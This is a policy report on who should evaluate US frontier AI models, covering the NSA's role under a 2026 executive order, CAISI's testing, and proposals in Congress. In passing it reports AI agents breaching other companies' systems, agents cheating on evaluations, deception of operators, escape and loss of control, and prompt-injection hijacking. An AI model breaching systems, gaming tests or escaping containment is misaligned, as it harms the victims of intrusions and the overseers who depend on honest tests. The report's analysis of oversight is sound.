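# Distrust of security agencies and who should test frontier AI models

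## Who tests frontier AI models in the United States, and why trust matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, defines frontier models in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore drop off the frontier when a competitor releases a better one. Three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

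An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model could help a hacker, for example, a tester might give it a program with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and whether it can then write a working attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, which lets the tester compare one model with another. A threshold is the score above which some action follows, such as a closer look or a delay.

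Developers evaluate their own models, but they earn their money by releasing them and know less than an intelligence agency about how foreign hackers work. The risks also go well beyond hacking. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarizes it, distinguishes misuse (people using AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks), malfunction (including loss of human control over an AI system) and systemic harm such as mass job losses.

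Timing matters because a developer cannot fully undo a release. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run, attackers can start using it the day it comes out, while repairs may take weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company held it back from the public and gave a preview version to about 150 cyber defense organizations, hoping that they could patch the flaws first. In late July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

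Other governments also want to be able to judge these models themselves. Germany is setting up an AI security institute, and LawAI, a legal research organization, describes its core as a combination of the federal cybersecurity office, for "security", and the federal network regulator, for "safety". Neither agency is an intelligence service, whereas the United States has involved one.

### The agencies

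The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, is the main US agency for cyber operations and for signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. It takes in vast amounts of data every day, including intercepted foreign communications (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their systems.

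The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, the NSA among them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is a civilian body with no spying or policing role.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Gizmodo describes it as the federal government's main AI testing unit. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

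The executive order that created the new federal testing program does not mention CAISI, though someone reading that description might expect CAISI to run it.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The signed order gives the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

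Section 3 of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the testing program. Trump gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to do the work: the Treasury secretary; the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the CISA director. They had to consult three more: the White House chief of staff, acting through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy; the president's science adviser; and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The duty to consult meant they had to hear from Commerce and NIST but did not need their agreement.

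The officials' first task was a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted its developer's instructions, would not count under Section 3 unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into models, toward AI security.

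A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean that the director sets the threshold or that the director decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs. Under either reading, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. This second list omits Commerce, NIST and the Treasury, although the Treasury otherwise helps to lead the whole exercise. NIST therefore has a say in how the test works but no formal say in which models count as covered.

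The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that, because of the secrecy, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the criteria, and outsiders cannot comment on them as they usually could on a federal standard. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label.

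Section 3 then told the officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property. The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is not necessarily the date of public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's window would open on August 2. The public's wait from September 1 to October 1 would be the company's own choice.

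The order does not cover cases where the testers have not finished after 30 days, or where they and the developer disagree about how serious a flaw is. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.

Under the order, the government and the developer are also to choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and giving a power grid operator early access clearly serves that purpose. But the order sets no criteria for who qualifies, and Ropes & Gray points out that early access to the most capable models could give recipients a competitive advantage.

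Finally, under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security, a legal journal, considers this disclaimer nearly unavoidable because the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would have stopped any attempt.

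Clause 3(c), however, limits only what officials may do under Section 3. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ended public access to them as well. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. That is a judgment about how companies will behave under pressure, and two cases in one month are thin evidence for a lasting system. But they do show that developers cannot rely on clause 3(c) to keep the government from intervening in a release.

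The officials met their August deadline, but the White House has withheld the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. People briefed on the framework told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models. If they are right, it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Section 3 makes no such exception. Excluding these models is strange on security grounds, because no developer can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

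### What a testing body needs

The order settles who is in charge, but not whether they can do the job. The capacity to oversee AI can usefully be divided into four parts: access to the models, expertise, legal authority, and results that other people believe.

Officials use the word "access" for several things. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model, the kind of access Section 3 covers. The distinction matters because the NSA is a customer as well as a tester, so it may find that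 a model is dangerous and want it for that reason. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency already uses a version of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

The Brennan Center's account of the agencies' expertise is bleak. CISA has lost a third of its workforce under the current administration, along with almost every senior career official. The Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the skills to lead on AI as a whole. The NSA escaped the deepest cuts, but it lost leaders in 2025 to what the Brennan Center describes as a politically motivated purge. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who will do technical work such as building the benchmark.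 Outsiders cannot see the tests, so these problems do not prove that the tests are poor, but they do suggest that the NSA has a central role partly because the alternatives are weak.

Authority is the power to demand a model, set a binding threshold and act on the result. Under the order, the NSA director can label a model but cannot demand to see it. Only Congress could change that permanently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill under which the Energy Department, rather than the NSA or NIST, would run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems.

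A finding that a model is dangerous has an effect only if people believe it and act on it. A developer has to delay the release, or a utility has to patch its systems, and if the matter becomes political, members of Congress have to accept the finding too. When these people can't see the test, they have only the tester's reputation to go on. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the order on these grounds, saying that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside has both the position and the skills to catch a mistake.

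Distrust could damage each of the four parts. A company that distrusts the tester may withhold its models, and a skilled engineer may decline to work there. Legislators who distrust an agency may refuse it new powers or take away existing ones. A skeptical public may dismiss even a correct finding. How much of this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for companies, legislators and voters.

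### Three kinds of trust

People who say they trust or distrust an agency can mean different things. Trust in competence is the belief that the agency can do its job. Trust in restraint is the belief that it will not misuse its powers or what it learns. Trust in independence is the belief that politicians and companies do not dictate its findings.

People can respect the NSA's technical skill and still distrust it. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A month earlier, officials had told reporters that a new AI contract for the spy agencies would contain a carve-out to keep the model from being used on Americans' data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The carve-out reflects a worry about the agencies' restraint, not their skill. The purge of 2025 raises a different doubt, that an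 NSA director who reported an inconvenient result might lose the job.

Budd also asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research, after reports that officials had told it to stop. His request shows that being part of a civilian department does not guarantee independence. CAISI may look less threatening than a spy agency because it does not intercept anyone's messages, but the president can fire the head of its department at will.

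Each kind of distrust needs a different remedy. Better staff and more money can address doubts about competence. Doubts about restraint require either legal limits and someone to enforce them, or a tester with no surveillance powers to misuse. Doubts about independence require protecting the tester's leaders, budget and right to publish, since moving the work from one presidential appointee to another does little.

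### The question and four answers

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Congress let Section 702, the NSA's main surveillance law, lapse, partly because members did not trust the people who would run it. The NSA was gaining responsibility for AI as it lost the trust of some of the legislators who oversee it. Does such distrust limit how far security agencies can oversee AI, and could a civilian or independent body be given the job of testing instead?

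Supporters of the security agencies cite the agencies' expertise and knowledge of the threat. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models with hacking uses, though Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

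Supporters of a civilian body would give the testing to CAISI or a stronger institution. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

A third camp would bring in outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models and government agencies make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

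Others want no gatekeeper. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including on speech. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that a secret testing regime will become as prescriptive as a licensing system.

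## The case for giving the mandate to security agencies

Representative Himes spoke about early access at a Politico conference in May 2026, while officials were still arguing over who should test the models. The White House had proposed an evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials were resisting, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Defense One. Himes called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it had to have the most capable hacking tools. His argument supports early access for the NSA, but it does not follow that the agency should also decide which models are dangerous. Himes himself wanted people "across the government" to look at them.

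The officials behind Executive Order 14409 have mostly argued that the matter is urgent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the administration to take the models' hacking abilities seriously, Lawfare reports. SOFX quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, describing AI systems as "the most powerful tools we have ever had" for hardening computer networks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the voluntary design in August at Black Hat, a security conference. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it came into being. These are reasons to move quickly and avoid formal rules, but they don't explain why the NSA should set the threshold rather than NIST.

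The clearest proposal in Congress for an NSA role is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced on July 21, 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer. Fines would start at $100,000 a day. A new board inside NIST, a civilian agency, would decide which capabilities count as dangerous, with members from five agencies and from outside government. In a speech reproduced in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), he said that the worst national security failures often happen when officials recognize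 a threat but wait for a crisis before acting.

These positions rest on four claims: that testers can measure some dangers only with classified knowledge, that the security agencies already have the people and facilities, that test results can be dangerous, and that AI companies already share secrets with these agencies.

### Knowledge that outsiders lack

Grading a test requires knowing the right answers. If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, the grader must judge whether the design would work, and US law keeps the knowledge needed to do so secret. Most engineers at an AI company could not make that judgment, and the company could not lawfully keep the information needed to check the model's answers.

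Anthropic dealt with this problem by partnering in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous information out of them. They then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

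Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. To check it, the company took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. This allowed testing without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations. The NNSA confirmed which prompts were harmful, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

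Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall, which implies that about three quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the test set at more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would produce many false alarms across millions of ordinary conversations. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

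The nuclear classifier is the best public example of a test that needed the government's secrets, but it is weaker evidence for giving a spy agency the testing mandate. The NNSA guards weapons designs and does not intercept messages. Its experts condensed what they knew into a list that a private company could use, and they had no power over whether Anthropic released a model.

Hacking is also easier to grade than weapons design, because a tester can run the attack and see whether it gives control of the target computer. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a June 2026 letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many of them said they regularly used other models for the same work.

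Classified knowledge does matter for hacking in two other ways. A tester who knows what Chinese or Russian hackers can already do can judge how much a new model would add. Some targets are also secret. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Warner had told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing this to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. The official cautioned that finding the weaknesses that fast did not mean the model could exploit them that fast. Either way, only someone with access to those systems could have run the test, whereas testing a hospital's software requires no such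 clearance.

### People, buildings and the AI Security Center

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, where much of the world's most advanced code-breaking takes place.

The AI Security Center, which the NSA announced in September 2023, would do most of the testing. The NSA says the center's goal is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia and other agencies. In April 2024 the center published guidance with CISA, the FBI and allied governments on how to run AI systems securely. Advice on protecting models from theft is useful, but it does not show that the center can measure what a model can do. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the center a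 role in working with industry to make data centers and advanced AI more secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing and research.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He doesn't name the models or their developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers caught real dangers. He also thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new federal AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that appointment in October.

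CAISI, a civilian agency, can do some of this testing too. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff could see what the models would do without them. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through a task force that CAISI convenes. A civilian tester can therefore borrow cleared people and secure rooms if the security agencies are willing to lend them.

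Some also doubt that any agency can do the job. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, said it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models "at the pace AI is advancing". The Brennan Center points out that Trump's order has no staffing plan for the NSA or CISA.

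### Results that could do harm

A full report on a model's hacking ability might contain the unknown flaws it found, the attacks it wrote and the prompts that produced them. Anyone who obtained the report before software makers fixed the flaws could use it to carry out attacks. Secrecy also keeps the test valid, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would no longer be a good measure of its ability.

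The encryption scare of 2026 is the strongest example so far. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The matter stayed secret for months. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged the owners of sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Its press release, quoted in Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, referred to "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed. Three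 days later OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat.

This episode supports some secrecy, because an early announcement could have sent other governments looking for the same weaknesses. It also shows the limits of secrecy, because banks, hospitals and software companies had to change their encryption, and they could not do that until someone warned them. The replacement standards came from NIST, a civilian agency.

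Officials can also withhold the dangerous details and still publish a conclusion. CAISI has done this with Chinese models. Budd's letter credits it with publishing research on serious security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, so that businesses could avoid them. The hazard argument supports withholding lists of unfixed flaws and working attacks, but it is much less persuasive for withholding a model's overall score or the threshold.

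The encryption disclosures and the nuclear work show that the companies are willing to share secrets with security agencies, but they share them with civilian bodies too. In the encryption case they told both CAISI and the NSA, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to their models, classifiers and training data.

### An agency that also exploits flaws

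The main objection to the NSA is that it also breaks into foreign computers, and to do so it needs flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Once the maker repairs a flaw, the NSA loses a way in, so its officials have a reason to keep some flaws secret even though everyone who runs the software has a reason to want them fixed. Testing frontier models worsens this conflict, because a proper test has the model examine real software, where it may find real flaws. The NSA could also have a powerful new tool for finding flaws up to 30 days before banks or utilities got it. Under the June 5 memorandum, as Defense One describes it, defense and intelligence agencies must also give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

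The government handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers a flaw not publicly known submits it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and any that have an interest respond. If they cannot agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and State as well as the CIA and the Defense Department. They weigh how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and how valuable it is for spying. The board reconsiders each retained flaw every year.

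The process has weak points that matter for AI testing. The NSA runs its secretariat, and its deliberations are secret. Its charter also allows agreements with private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements, to limit what the government may reveal. Trump's order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers hand over models, and nobody has said publicly how those terms would apply to a flaw that a company's model finds in someone else's software.

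Ten agencies also cannot debate flaws one at a time at the rate AI models can now find them. The intelligence director's office reported that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in 2023, without saying how many the government kept. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

The theft of EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, shows what can go wrong. The tool exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, and it let an attacker take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack,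 which the United States blamed on North Korea, used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which the White House later estimated had cost more than $10 billion.

In the NSA's defense, Microsoft released a patch two months before WannaCry, and the victims had not installed it. But an earlier warning would have given them years instead of weeks to act. The leak also weakens the argument that secure buildings would keep models safe, since the NSA failed to protect one of its most valuable tools. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would receive the weights of every frontier model.

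Officials have replied to the general charge that agencies hoard flaws, though not in detail to the version about AI. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in 2014 that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve national security. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, in products that Americans make or use. It may have exploited some of them before disclosing them. In January 2020 the agency reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit, which it had rarely done before. Its encryption warning in December 2026 also counts in its favor, because the agency reads foreign messages and the stronger codes it told everyone to use make that harder. But the Snowden documents contain evidence that the NSA had weakened a cryptographic standard. Another reply is that people who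 attack networks for a living make the best testers of an attacking tool. That is probably right, and it is a good reason to include NSA staff in the testing.

Trump's order contains a partial remedy. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, with help from the NSA and CISA. If testers sent every flaw they found during a model review straight to the clearinghouse, the NSA would have little chance to withhold any. The Federal Register text does not require this or mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

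### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

The classified benchmark covers only hacking, so it leaves out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It would also miss problems that appear only after release. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that about a third of AI-related security incidents involve weaknesses specific to AI, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model, and that these risks develop once people are using the model.

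The NSA's narrow expertise weakens the case for making it the general tester, because the argument from classified knowledge leads to a different agency for each danger. The Energy Department holds nuclear secrets. Health agencies and national laboratories have most of the expertise on dangerous pathogens. Research on whether models deceive their developers or resist correction comes mostly from the companies, universities and the AI security institutes, and much of it is public. Warner's bill would define frontier models by serious risks to national security, the economy or public health and safety, yet it would send all of them to the NSA, whose expertise is in codes and networks.

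## The case for a civilian government body

Each agency tests for the kind of danger it knows, and someone has to combine those tests. Supporters of a civilian body would give that job to a laboratory like NIST. NIST can publish its methods and results, so outsiders can check them. It does not break into foreign computers, so it does not have the NSA's conflict of interest over disclosing software flaws. University researchers, companies and allied governments can work with it without security clearances.

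A civilian tester could be a center inside an existing department or a new authority created by law. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, and a commerce secretary can rename it or change its task without asking Congress. Congress could give a new authority its own budget and powers and limit who may dismiss its head. The Brennan Center envisions one that would test advanced models and potentially license them. The United States has no such authority, so the American evidence on civilian testing comes from CAISI.

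### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which came out of an executive order by President Joe Biden (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). It also tested a model with its British counterpart before the model's release.

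In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Many expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, but its staff kept testing models. The center now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of human control is not among those examples, although the center's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

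The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of participating developers to five, including the three leading US developers. NIST said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, so CAISI can retest a model once people have found new uses for it. Lutnick had made the center the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. A month after the May agreements, Trump gave the decision on covered models to the NSA director.

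In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the bills in Congress and most of the center's published work use the older name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, even though Trump's June order had left it out.

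### What CAISI published about DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on May 1, 2026, shows what a civilian tester can publish. It gives the scores, method and settings for an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI staff tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that they were running the model properly.

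To combine the results into one number, they used an approach based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and scaled the abilities so that every 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a given task.

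OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 means that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times out of ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Much of the difference came from tests DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But on three mathematics competitions, it scored within three points of GPT-5.5.

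The hacking score matters most for security, but it is one of the less certain scores because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. The eight-month figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and on the equal weights. CAISI published these choices, so a critic can recalculate the result with different ones. Nobody outside the government can do that with the NSA's classified benchmark. CAISI also reported a result unfavorable to American companies, finding that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

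CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private but publishes the scores, which is relevant to the argument that publishing a test spoils it. The same arrangement could work for a hacking benchmark.

CAISI has also published on Chinese models since June, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 17, rated the open-weight model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. It also reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping users develop working attacks. CAISI later published a notice on a successor, GLM-5.3.

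All of these models are foreign, and anyone could already download DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 when CAISI reported on them. Publishing the results therefore didn't reduce any American developer's sales or reveal its secrets. Publishing results for an unreleased American model is much harder, because the developer has shared the model in confidence and may object to a bad result. The joint test with the British is a precedent, but CAISI did it with a willing developer and under an earlier administration.

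### Proposals in Congress

In a June 26 letter published by his office, Senator Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the center's staff had become "a trusted resource" for the leading developers. He described CAISI and the NSA as partners and did not want to take testing away from the NSA.

He got little of what he wanted. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The center still issues guidance, including a draft on how to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

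On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed legislative plan, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also override many state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

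Congress cannot vote on a discussion draft until someone introduces it as a bill, but parts of this one have since moved separately. The part on CAISI has a counterpart in the AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. It would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, a fifth of the sum in the draft. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the center might need even more than the amendments proposed.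 The committee gave the center a new task, tracking how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

Authorizing money does not provide it. Congress decides each year how much to appropriate, and it can appropriate less than the authorized sum.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23, turns the draft's rules for developers into a bill. It would make the largest developers publish their plans for managing risk, report serious incidents and pay for independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would certify the auditors and receive their reports. The center would then supervise outside audits as well as run its own tests.

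The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action as of early September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his request to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17 and none had reached the floor. Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

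Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released six AI safety principles on October 7. Under them, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including for preventing loss of control. Government testers and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. An aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, and that outside testers might be better placed to see whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

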